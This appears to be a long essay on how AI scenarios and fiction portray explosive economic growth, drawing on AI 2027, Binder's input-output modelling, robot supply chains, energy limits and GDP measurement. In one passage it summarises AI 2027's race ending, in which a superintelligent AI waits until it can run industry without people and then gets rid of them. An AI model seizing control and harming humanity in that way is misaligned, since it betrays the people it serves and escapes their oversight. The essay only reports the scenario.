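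The sidebar also says that growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. It defines one order of magnitude as doubling in two years instead of twenty, so 1.5 means doubling about every seven and a half months, or growing roughly 200 percent a year. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the final version of the text, uses much lower figures in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), where half-hearted automation means growth of 25 percent a year and full automation means 50 percent. Alexander may have meant an early stage of the boom, or just wanted round numbers for an example. Still, the same team has given two different accounts of how fast this economy grows, and the sidebar's rate is four times Alexander's higher figure.

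Alexander's figures do explain why governments in the story behave as they do. After five years, an economy growing at 50 percent a year would be two and a half times as large as a rival that started at the same size and grew at 25 percent. A government that expected this would find it very hard to hold back.

The other main evidence for the boom comes from the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Alexander describes Willow Run, the bomber plant that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was finishing a bomber every hour. It had almost unlimited money and official support, talented managers, and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to have all of these. Rivalry with China would win it the government's support, and investors would rush to fund it. In 2025, OpenAI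 was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

The story then goes further and has AI do in one year what took three in the 1940s. Alexander is sceptical of this step, though only on the basis of "vague heuristics", and defers to the forecasters on the team. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that AI could direct every worker by phone and track every supplier's deliveries. They also mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, and write that they would have projected much faster growth if they had fully believed it. The speed they chose is therefore a compromise between that claim and the well-documented precedent of the 1940s.

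The wartime comparison is also weak because governments got their planes and tanks partly by taking materials away from consumer goods, as the sidebar mentions. In the story, most of the new capacity goes into further expansion, yet consumers also become fabulously rich. Both could happen if output grows fast enough, but the wartime economy isn't an example of that.

### What the writers have said since

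In 2026 Eli Lifland told AXRP that the doubling times of robots are hard to predict exactly, and that the team hadn't thought much about why two years pass between the arrival of superintelligence and the end of humanity. The AI waits mainly because it wants to be certain it can run the world's industry without people before it gets rid of them. The plot of the race ending therefore needs the boom, and the boom's length depends on how long it takes to build industry that can run without people.

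According to Lifland, the forecasts of computing power came early and went into the story nearly unchanged, because those figures could be adjusted without affecting much else. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive, and how quickly it would improve, came later and mostly served to explain what the team already thought. Moving events back a year or halving the pace of progress would have meant rewriting large parts of the text. By publication, the writers had begun to doubt that one company would be so far ahead of the rest, but they kept its lead because changing it would have affected everything else. With GATE, a user who doubts an assumption can change it and rerun the model within minutes. A finished story is much harder to revise, so it may still contain assumptions that its writers have given up.

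Lifland also points out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will leave out extraordinary ones, even when at least one is likely over the course of the story. If the chance of something extraordinary is 3 percent each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, while recognising that critics would have seized on each of them as absurd.

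This applies well to the story's economy, which only grows. No factory fails, no bank collapses, and the narrator remarks that the stock market crashes people once feared never came. Smooth growth may well be the best guess for each month and still be unlikely to continue through all of them.

### A story with a growth model behind it

The AI Futures Project published its next long scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the scenario's writers put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

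This time the writers had an economic model. According to a footnote, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 percent a year, or a doubling every sixteen months. The summary adds that growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33 and that the agreement limits it to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The story includes strict limits on AI and robot production, and growth would be faster without them, according to the footnote.

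A story that uses a model's number has to be more specific than one that uses a word like "stratospheric". According to the footnote, real wealth for the average person also rises about 200-fold, because the population hardly changes and everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend". The world economy produces about $14,000 per person a year today. Two hundred times that is nearly $3 million, and a writer has to imagine what everyone would do with it. The treaty also has a clear economic meaning, because limiting robots limits growth.

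But the number is in footnote 99, where a reader noticed GDP growing by "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of one followed by 200 zeros. This was obviously a slip, perhaps easy to miss because no scene depended on the figure.

### Slower robots and faster minds

*Android Dreams* (2025) focuses on the robot business more than the AI laboratory. A fictional robotics company called Waytek expands from one line of work to the next, and fitting robots into real workplaces takes as much time as developing the AI. Waytek and its imitators buy their hardware from China, where costs follow Wright's law, an observed pattern in which the cost of a product falls by a steady percentage each time production doubles. In the story, that percentage is 20, so every order from an American robot company helps Chinese manufacturers pull further ahead. The Chinese government also wants to move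 quickly because its ageing population leaves fewer people to work.

Wright's law, though not a growth model, gives the price of a robot, which the growth models in the previous section leave out. After ten doublings, production is about a thousand times higher and the cost has fallen to 11 percent of its original level, so a $50,000 robot would cost about $5,400. A writer can use figures like these to work out when a bakery or a small farm would buy one.

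In *Android Dreams*, robots produce half of world GDP by 2045. This doesn't require explosive growth. If the human half of the economy had grown at 3 percent a year since 2025, and robots produced as much again by 2045, the whole economy would have grown by an average of 6.6 percent a year. Readers can learn from a share of output who or what is doing the work, but they can't work out the growth rate without knowing how the rest of output changed.

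L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) covers fifteen years, which is long enough for important subjects to drop out of the story. A reader commented beneath it that the AI companies would have replaced the American government by the end, because nobody had nationalised them and they controlled the robots. The reply was that politicians are good at spotting threats to their power, and that the scenario doesn't mention companies at all in the mid and late 2030s. Readers of a general history may hardly notice this gap, but it matters a lot for the economy, because somebody has to own the machines and decide how much of their output to reinvest, and that decision sets the growth rate.

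A commenter in the same discussion could see arguments both for a permanent order becoming locked in over the long run and for competition growing so fierce that nobody has anything to spare. The commenter associated the second outcome with the economist Robin Hanson.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes that second kind of world at length. An em is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Anyone with a computer can make another em, so workers are plentiful and wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Ordinary humans live outside the ems' cities, mostly on income from investments. The economy doubles about once a month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year.

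In a simple growth model that Hanson published in 2001, machine intelligence raises growth from about 4 percent a year to around 40 percent, far short of monthly doubling. His book gets the monthly doubling mainly from a historical pattern. Hanson estimates that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every thousand years and the industrial economy every fifteen. Each change made growth about 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. The pattern is striking, but it consists of only two jumps, and their causes have very little to do with each other.

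The book has no plot and hardly any individual characters. It describes its world topic by topic, like a travel guide or an encyclopedia, with chapters on subjects such as buildings, work and family life. This lets Hanson work out the consequences of one assumption in dozens of areas that a plot would not cover.

One result is that this growth would feel slow to most ems. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so the month in which the economy doubles lasts more than eighty years for an em. At that speed, growth is under 1 percent a year, and most ems would think of their economy as sluggish. Similarly, the AI managing the boom in *AI 2027* thinks about 200 times as fast as a person and lives through a century in six months. The robots' economy doubles in a year of human time, which is about two hundred years for its manager. Stories about fast growth nearly always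 describe it from the point of view of people, who can barely follow it. The ems or AIs running the factories might mostly notice the waiting, such as the time it takes cement to set.

### Two older works of fiction

Fiction writers were portraying very fast economies long before anyone had a growth model of AI. In R. A. Lafferty's short story "Slow Tuesday Night" (1965), people have lost a mental block that used to make them hesitate, and a whole career now fits into a few hours. Basil Bagelbaker starts the evening as a beggar and makes and loses four fortunes before it ends. A philosopher writes his great work in seven minutes. Lafferty conveys a very fast economy better than most forecasters do, because readers see people treating it as normal. But Basil's fortunes disappear as quickly as they come, and the story doesn't show whether all this turnover makes the city any richer.

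Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family while machines turn more and more of the solar system into computers. Between scenes, Stross inserts short bulletins on the state of the world, often with an estimate of total computing power. Eventually a new economic system called Economics 2.0 appears, and nobody can take part in it without ceasing to be human. The family can tell that enormous things are happening but can't understand them. Their confusion seems believable in such an economy, although it also lets Stross avoid explaining how the new system works. Stross measures growth in computing power, which could rise a billionfold while the production of food and houses hardly changed.

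### How the techniques compare

A stated growth rate is the easiest thing to check, as long as it's clear what is growing. The clearest rate in AI 2027 is for the special economic zones, and even fast growth there can take a long time to raise world growth much. Suppose the zones start with 1 percent of world output and double every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. World growth in the first year is then only about 4 percent. It takes between five and six years to reach 30 percent, when the zones produce more than a quarter of world output. A character living far from a zone could reasonably notice little change for most of those years.

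The web version of *AI 2027* also has a running panel of figures beside the text. For late 2026 it lists $1 trillion of global spending on AI hardware, AI's 2.5 percent share of American power capacity and OpenBrain's revenue of $35 billion a year. The panel keeps the reader aware of dates and quantities without interrupting the story, and Lifland told AXRP that figures of this kind were easy to revise. It's a good device, and Stross's bulletins do something similar. But the headline figures for 2026 cover chips, electricity and one company's accounts, not wages, prices or total output, so the reader has to take growth outside AI on trust.

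The Dow at one million, by contrast, needs no explanation, and anyone with a pension can appreciate it. But it is a poor measure of the economy, because share prices depend much more directly on current and expected profits than on output. A story that reported only the stock market would show just how shareholders were doing in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, where nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Those owners receive about 80 percent more than they would have without AI, although GDP is only 32 percent higher.

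Historical comparisons, such as to Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, give the reader a real place and dates, and they counter the objection that nothing has ever moved so fast. They work best for a single factory or product. Ford had one customer, who wanted one type of bomber and would pay for every one the plant could make. A boom across the whole economy would need thousands of different products in the right proportions, and buyers for them.

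Following a single household, as Stross does, brings in most of what the other techniques leave out, because a family has to live somewhere, buy things and decide whether the children should train for anything. But one family may be unusual. The electrician and her unemployed brother from the previous section live in the same economy, yet a story about only her would give readers the opposite impression of it from a story about only him. Including both would help, as would showing how common each case is.

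Most of these works rely on summary, where a sentence covers months and the subject is "people", "Wall Street" or "the robot economy". Some of that is unavoidable when so much happens so quickly. Alexander says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the story is vague about social changes after superintelligence partly because they depend on which inventions arrive, and in what order. Summary suits this uncertainty, but it also lets a writer skip the practical details of building things. Governments can open new economic zones all over the world in half a sentence. In a scene, the writer would have to choose a country and a site, and decide who used to live there and where the first shipload of steel came from. AI 2027 comes closest to this detail when it describes factory workers, whom AI systems watch through cameras and tell exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Readers would probably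 learn more about the boom from a few pages about one of these workers on an ordinary shift than they do from the Dow.

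## How machines that build machines would grow, and the physical details stories leave out

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build and run the factories that make more machines. The growth models described earlier don't show how such an industry would work. Since 2025 a few researchers have tried to work this out from factory accounts, parts lists and official statistics on what industries buy from each other. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the industrial explosion gets about 1 percent of the attention given to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up research on AI.

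### Three stages

Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. In the first, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them and reorganises whole factories around what it learns. *AI 2027* shows this stage when its factory workers follow instructions from a phone to install equipment. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early and spread quickly.

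Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction might raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and the best firms are about three times as productive as average. The number of manual workers might also double as people who lose office jobs look for other work. Multiplying these three factors (2 × 3 × 2) gives 12, which they round to 10.

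The tenfold figure looks generous. A firm may be ahead because it has newer machines or a better location, and its competitors can't get either from advice through an earpiece. Some of a good firm's lead also comes from its good workers, so the multiplication partly counts their contribution twice. And ten times as many cars would need nearly ten times as much steel, wherever the labour came from. But if the figure is anywhere near right, much of the boom in a story could happen while people still do the physical work, because a tenfold rise is almost nine years of growth at 30 percent.

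In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A set of factories would make copies of the robots together, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. Few robots would copy themselves individually. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that factories used to build more factories could double in a year or less. American manufacturers add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (their note has "billions", an obvious slip). If all that value took the form of new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night would shorten that time, and Davidson and Hadshar think expert AI management could cut it by another factor of two to four.

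The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as an average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so it could pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the manufacturer spreads over perhaps ten years. An industry that doubles every few months has to pay for entire new factories almost at once, and building one in weeks costs far more than building it in a year. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management then shortens it to about one year.

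Both one-year estimates depend on a guess about how much AI would improve production. Davidson and Hadshar close with a looser figure, "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

They also expect the growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. Judging by cost records from other industries, the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take half a year each and the three after that a quarter of a year each. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. This is the "Type II" curve from Trammell and Korinek's survey.

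The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of things. Small organisms copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots too. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats such comparisons as weak evidence and argues that futurists have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to make.

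### The von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed estimate for the second stage. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses American input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from the others. The method is easiest to follow with two industries.

A simple model economy consists of a machine works and a power station, which both use the same kind of machine. Each machine in the works makes one new machine a year, using one unit of electricity, and each machine in the power station generates one unit a year. One machine in ten wears out every year. If each industry starts with 100 machines, the works makes 100 new ones in the first year. Twenty replace the machines that wore out, and the other 80 raise the total from 200 to 280, an increase of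 40 percent. If each industry gets half of the new machines, the economy can grow by 40 percent again the next year.

Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. With 150 machines in the works and 50 in the power station, there is only enough electricity to build 50 new machines. Twenty of those replace worn-out ones, so the economy grows by 15 percent. So 40 percent is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its net output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate for any number of industries.

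With hundreds of industries, lists and tables of numbers take the place of single ones:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up while producing it, such as the steel that goes into cars. Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out. K is the equipment each industry needs for each unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The von Neumann rate is the g that balances the equation when every industry's output is positive. The solution also gives the right size for each industry relative to the others.

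Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented the tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but predicting five years of ordinary growth is much easier than predicting an economy made up almost entirely of factories that build factories.

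### A doubling in about a year

Binder models 398 industries using the production methods of 2017, except that robots and computers do all the work. The table gives the results for factories that run day and night, with some downtime for maintenance. It shows ordinary yearly growth, converted from Binder's continuous rates. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
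|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all net output reinvested | 134% | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 120% | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 101% | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 80% | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

If factories keep their present hours, the growth rate in the last row falls to 26 percent a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. These rates are for physical output. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP because the prices needed for the conversion would change drastically.

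Robots cost little in this calculation compared with the labour they replace. At $30 an hour, a robot working nearly all the time replaces about $260,000 of human labour a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in Binder's table rises from 11 months to 18. That cuts the growth rate by about 40 percent, though Binder writes that the change would make no significant difference. Computing could plausibly cost ten times as much, because Binder assumes that one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations per second) can do what a human brain does, and he takes that figure from an estimate with a plausible range spanning a factor of ten thousand.

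Construction lags matter more. A construction lag is the time between committing resources to a factory or power plant and getting output from it. During that time the steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy could otherwise grow, the more this costs. In the simplest case, where everything takes L years to build and the continuous growth rate without delay would be a, the rate falls to the g that solves

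g = a × e^(−gL)

If a is 0.8 and L is one year, g is 0.49, so growth drops from 123 percent a year to 63.

Lags slow the whole economy less than this, because about half of its capital is equipment, which can arrive within weeks. Builders also commit materials gradually, so a factory that takes a year to finish has an average lag of about six months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a full two-year lag for buildings slows growth considerably, but the economy still grows about 62 percent a year if equipment takes five weeks.

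The savings rate, the share of output that people invest rather than consume, makes the largest difference in the table. The last row uses a standard rule for weighing present against future consumption, which roughly halves the growth rate. By Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder expects rivalry between countries and between companies to push reinvestment well above half, but this is a guess about politics that input-output tables can't support.

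Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but provided very little evidence about how likely it was. That seems right, since the calculation starts after full automation and doesn't estimate the chance of reaching it. But the calculation does narrow the dispute, because someone who accepts full automation and still expects 3 percent growth has to explain why people would leave most of this capacity unused.

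### Why the first doubling takes longer

The maximum growth rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares that mix with today's, which is very different.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Raw metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
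| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Robot-making is a small industry even in an economy where machines build machines. Someone walking through such an economy would mostly see building sites, foundries and machine shops, though stories about robot factories tend to focus on the robots.

The two-industry economy shows why the change takes time. It starts with 1,000 machines, of which 760 make consumer goods that people won't give up. The other 240, split equally between the works and the power station, make 120 new machines a year. A hundred of those replace worn-out ones, which leaves 20, so the economy grows only 2 percent in the first year. If all the extra machines go into making more machines, the total takes nine years to double. The next doubling takes just over three, because by then most of the machines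 are used to make more machines.

Binder's 71-industry model of the real economy shows the same pattern. After full automation, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two. The model gives 4.3 and 2.3 years if half of output is saved and the average construction lag is half a year. Machinery and metals could double within months, because they are tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would grow more slowly because it is already a big industry, needs a lot of equipment for each unit it sells, and supplies every other industry.

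Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year. On these figures, electricity supply would grow more slowly than the explosive rate for the first few years after robots could do everything. A story in which the whole economy takes off within months of a breakthrough needs either many spare power stations or growth that uses very little power.

Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them than before. A character three years into the boom might therefore have a well-paid factory job but be unable to afford a new kitchen. Abundance would take longer, since giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would require more than ten times today's physical output.

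### Gearboxes and factory floors

Binder's industries are broad categories, so a model that uses them can miss a shortage of one small part. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined individual parts for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work.

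Most parts would not limit the production of humanoids. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than a thousandth of them. The most limiting parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones for joints such as the elbows. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current production, but only if nobody else buys any reducers.

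Denain and Rivière expect this ceiling to rise. Making reducers requires micrometre precision, which is far less demanding than chipmaking and needs no clean room. If demand were enormous, suppliers might increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030. But robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, which could use up much of the gain.

Spending more money can only partly shorten the time it takes to build a factory. A determined company in China can build one in six to nine months, while most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months, so conversion makes more sense in the West. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They would need relatively few workers, about 40,000 to build the plants and 40,000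 to 120,000 to run them.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* reaches a million robots a month two years earlier, although it counts vehicles and fixed machines as robots and has superintelligent AI in charge. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that help build robots, so their ranges describe the start of a boom and are of little use for predicting its later years. The ranges are broadly compatible with Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation.

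### The dispute over chips

Every robot needs computing power as well as gearboxes, and people disagree about whether chip production could keep up. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that intelligence wouldn't help much, because a chip goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways engineers don't fully understand. Even a perfect analyst trying to raise the yield, the percentage of chips that work, would have to wait for the manufacturer to run real wafers through the factory and see what goes wrong.

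The most advanced chips also depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the website Live in the Future, which cites a Reuters analysis, ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, with targets of 60 for 2026 and 80 for 2027. That is growth of about 29 percent a year, nearly fast enough for an economy growing at 30 percent but much too slow for one that doubles every year.

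Caution slows the industry too. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* describes chipmakers who remember earlier gluts and are adding capacity more slowly than their customers would like. Two big memory manufacturers have said the current shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030. Robots wouldn't automatically change this, because owners would still have to believe demand would last before expanding.

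Data centres make up only 0.5 percent of Binder's fastest-growing economy. That alone doesn't show that chips won't limit growth, since a shortage of even a small input can delay everything that depends on it. The number of robots each chip can run matters more. Under Binder's assumption about the brain, a server with eight AI chips could run 30 robots, so 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. If each robot needs a hundred times as much computing, which is within the uncertainty, they would need about 270 million chips, and the chip supply could easily limit growth.

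Even Binder is less confident about complicated products such as chips and robots than about energy or mining. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that these products have long supply chains and might plausibly limit growth more than raw materials do. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could eventually grow about 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth. So the dispute is mostly about the first few doublings, when most near-future stories take place.

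### Oil, ore and the grid

Oil is the first natural resource to run short. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, producers had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels by the end of 2024, roughly half of what they can ever recover with known methods. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with today's techniques would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Making it five times larger would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than is left. At 30 percent annual growth, an economy becomes five times larger in just over six years, so characters in a story about a ten-year boom should see oil wells closing and trucks going electric well before the boom ends.

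Natural gas would last longer, until the stock of buildings and machines had grown about eightfold. There is enough coal for far more growth, but burning it would severely damage the climate. Switching entirely to electricity from solar panels and batteries would slow growth in Binder's economy from 120 percent a year to about 57 percent, at the costs expected for 2030. Nuclear power would allow about 65 percent. The solar figure may be optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which is shorter than most nights.

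Solar power could become much faster to build, though. Today's panels contain a lot of material to help them survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, because by the time it fails it is a tiny part of the total. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* designs a flimsy solar system and estimates that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has deployed at scale. Epoch AI could not name another public attempt to work out in this much detail what an army of AI workers could build.

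The demand for metals would change the landscape but barely slow growth, because mining is such a small part of the economy. As miners use up the richest deposits, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. A tonne of copper already takes about 200 tonnes of rock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, each tonne of copper would require 3.3 times as much equipment as it does now, so producing ten times as much copper would take about 33 times as much equipment. Iron, the most important metal, is plentiful even at that scale.

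Davidson and Hadshar guessed that resources wouldn't hold back an industrial explosion, since past shortages had never capped GDP growth. Some readers think this is too optimistic. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* replied that for most of history, populations were about as large as their land could feed, and would probably have grown much faster with unlimited good land. Both points can be true, because modern economies have been very good at finding substitutes but have never had to find them at ten times the present speed.

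Getting permission to connect a power station may take longer than building it. Manufacturing Dive reports that projects totalling more than 2,100 gigawatts are waiting to join the American grid, more than the grid's entire capacity. A connection takes three to seven years, and buyers also wait years for transformers. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would become 2.2 times as large during a three-year wait for a connection and 6.3 times as large during a seven-year wait.

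Data centres already face such delays, even though investors are eager to pay for them. According to Manufacturing Dive, industry analysts expect 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 to slip to 2028. Binder's shorter lags cover construction time, so a writer who uses them has to decide who removed the queue and what happened to the people who objected to the pylons.

### Land and waste heat

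Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This hardly matters now, because human energy use is tiny compared with sunlight. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* points out that if energy use keeps growing tenfold every century, in about 400 years it will exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, this would take about 35 years.

Trouble would start much earlier. People use about 18 terawatts today, counting all fuels. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, after clouds, ice and bright ground have reflected roughly 30 percent of what arrives. One percent of that is 1,220 terawatts, or 68 times current use. If output grows at 30 percent a year and each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of energy, the time to get there is

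t = ln 68 / ln 1.3 ≈ 16 years

If all this energy came from nuclear or fusion plants, it would add about 2.4 watts of heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly as much as the carbon dioxide from human activity traps now, so it would warm the planet noticeably. Another nine years of the same growth would multiply the heat by ten.

The result depends heavily on energy per unit of output staying constant. If it fell by 5 percent a year, reaching 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would take 20 years, and if it fell by 10 percent a year, it would take about 27. It might fall even faster if most of the growth came from software, medicine or entertainment. Factories in orbit would release their heat in space, and growth might not last that long.

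But an industrial explosion would at first raise energy use per unit of output, because the industries that produce buildings and machines use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the economy as a whole, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If energy use per unit of output doubled as these industries came to dominate the economy, the 16 years would shrink to between 13 and 14.

Solar power avoids most of the extra heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but it needs a lot of land. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. Supplying today's 18 terawatts would take 0.3 percent of the land. Supplying 1,220 terawatts would take a fifth of it, and six more years of growth would use up the rest. Copper would run out before then, because covering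 all the land would take more than three times as much as geologists have identified. A writer who powers a long boom with sunlight therefore has to decide whose land the panels cover and where the people who lived there went.

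## What a growth figure counts, and what very fast growth has looked like

Binder measures physical output because prices would change too drastically for a useful conversion to GDP. Any story that states a growth rate has the same problem. Steel and haircuts have no common unit, so statisticians multiply each quantity by a price and add up the results, and the total depends on which year's prices they use. The choice makes little difference in an ordinary year, but if one product becomes a thousand times cheaper, it can determine whether measured growth is explosive or stagnant.

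### Machines and haircuts

Suppose an economy sells only machines and haircuts. It starts by producing 50 of each a year, at $1 apiece. Machine output then doubles every year for ten years, which multiplies it by 1,024, and the price of a machine halves every year. Barbers still give 50 haircuts a year at $1 each, so people spend $50 on machines and $50 on haircuts every year.

At the original prices, the final year's 51,200 machines and 50 haircuts are worth $51,250, so the economy has grown 512-fold. At the final prices, a machine costs about a tenth of a cent. The original 50 machines and 50 haircuts are then worth $50.05 and the final output is worth $100, so the economy has only doubled.

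American statisticians have avoided both answers since 1996. They use a chained index, which compares each year only with the one before and multiplies the yearly changes together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, explains the method in a handbook chapter, *Estimating Methods* (2023). The formula for each year is

growth factor = √(growth factor at last year's prices × growth factor at this year's prices)

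In the first year of the example, output at last year's prices rises from $100 to $150, a factor of 1.5. At this year's prices it rises from $75 to $100, a factor of 1.33. The square root of 1.5 × 1.33 is 1.41, so the economy grows 41 percent. After ten years of growth at that rate, the economy is 32 times as large.

Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, explains chained growth with an example economy of computers and oranges. Chained growth is roughly an average of each product's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. If output is instead valued at fixed old prices, fast-growing computers get more and more weight, until oranges hardly count even though people still spend half their income on them.

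So the result depends on what people spend as well as on what factories make. If the price of a machine falls by three quarters every year instead of by half, machine output still rises 1,024-fold. But machines take a shrinking share of spending, so chained growth drops from 34 percent in the first year to about 0.1 percent in the tenth.

| Prices used | Growth over ten years if the machine price halves yearly | Growth over ten years if it falls by three quarters yearly |
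|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 512-fold (87% a year) | 512-fold (87% a year) |
| Chained | 32-fold (41% a year) | 2.1-fold (8% a year) |
| Final prices | 2-fold (7% a year) | 1.001-fold (0.01% a year) |

Two writers could describe the same rapid increase in machines and correctly report growth of 41 percent or 8 percent a year, depending on which prices they used. Old prices register the increase, but they can also greatly inflate growth figures, as Whelan (2000) shows with American data in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*. Growth in 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The last figure would count as explosive growth, but people living in the United States noticed nothing of the kind. The figure is so high because computing was extremely expensive in 1970, so 1970 prices gave the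 computers of 1998 an absurdly high value.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, illustrates the problem with a planet made of diamond. The planet would be worth an enormous sum at today's prices, but if anyone could reach it, diamonds would soon be as cheap as sand.

A price collapse of this kind is already happening in AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose 142 percent in 2025, to $219 billion. The price of AI output of a given quality was falling by about 94 percent a year, so quality-adjusted production rose by more than 2,200 percent. They also estimate that the value AI computation added in 2025, after electricity and labour costs, was about $250 billion at the prices people paid, but $31 trillion in inflation-adjusted 2023 dollars, roughly the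 size of the American economy.

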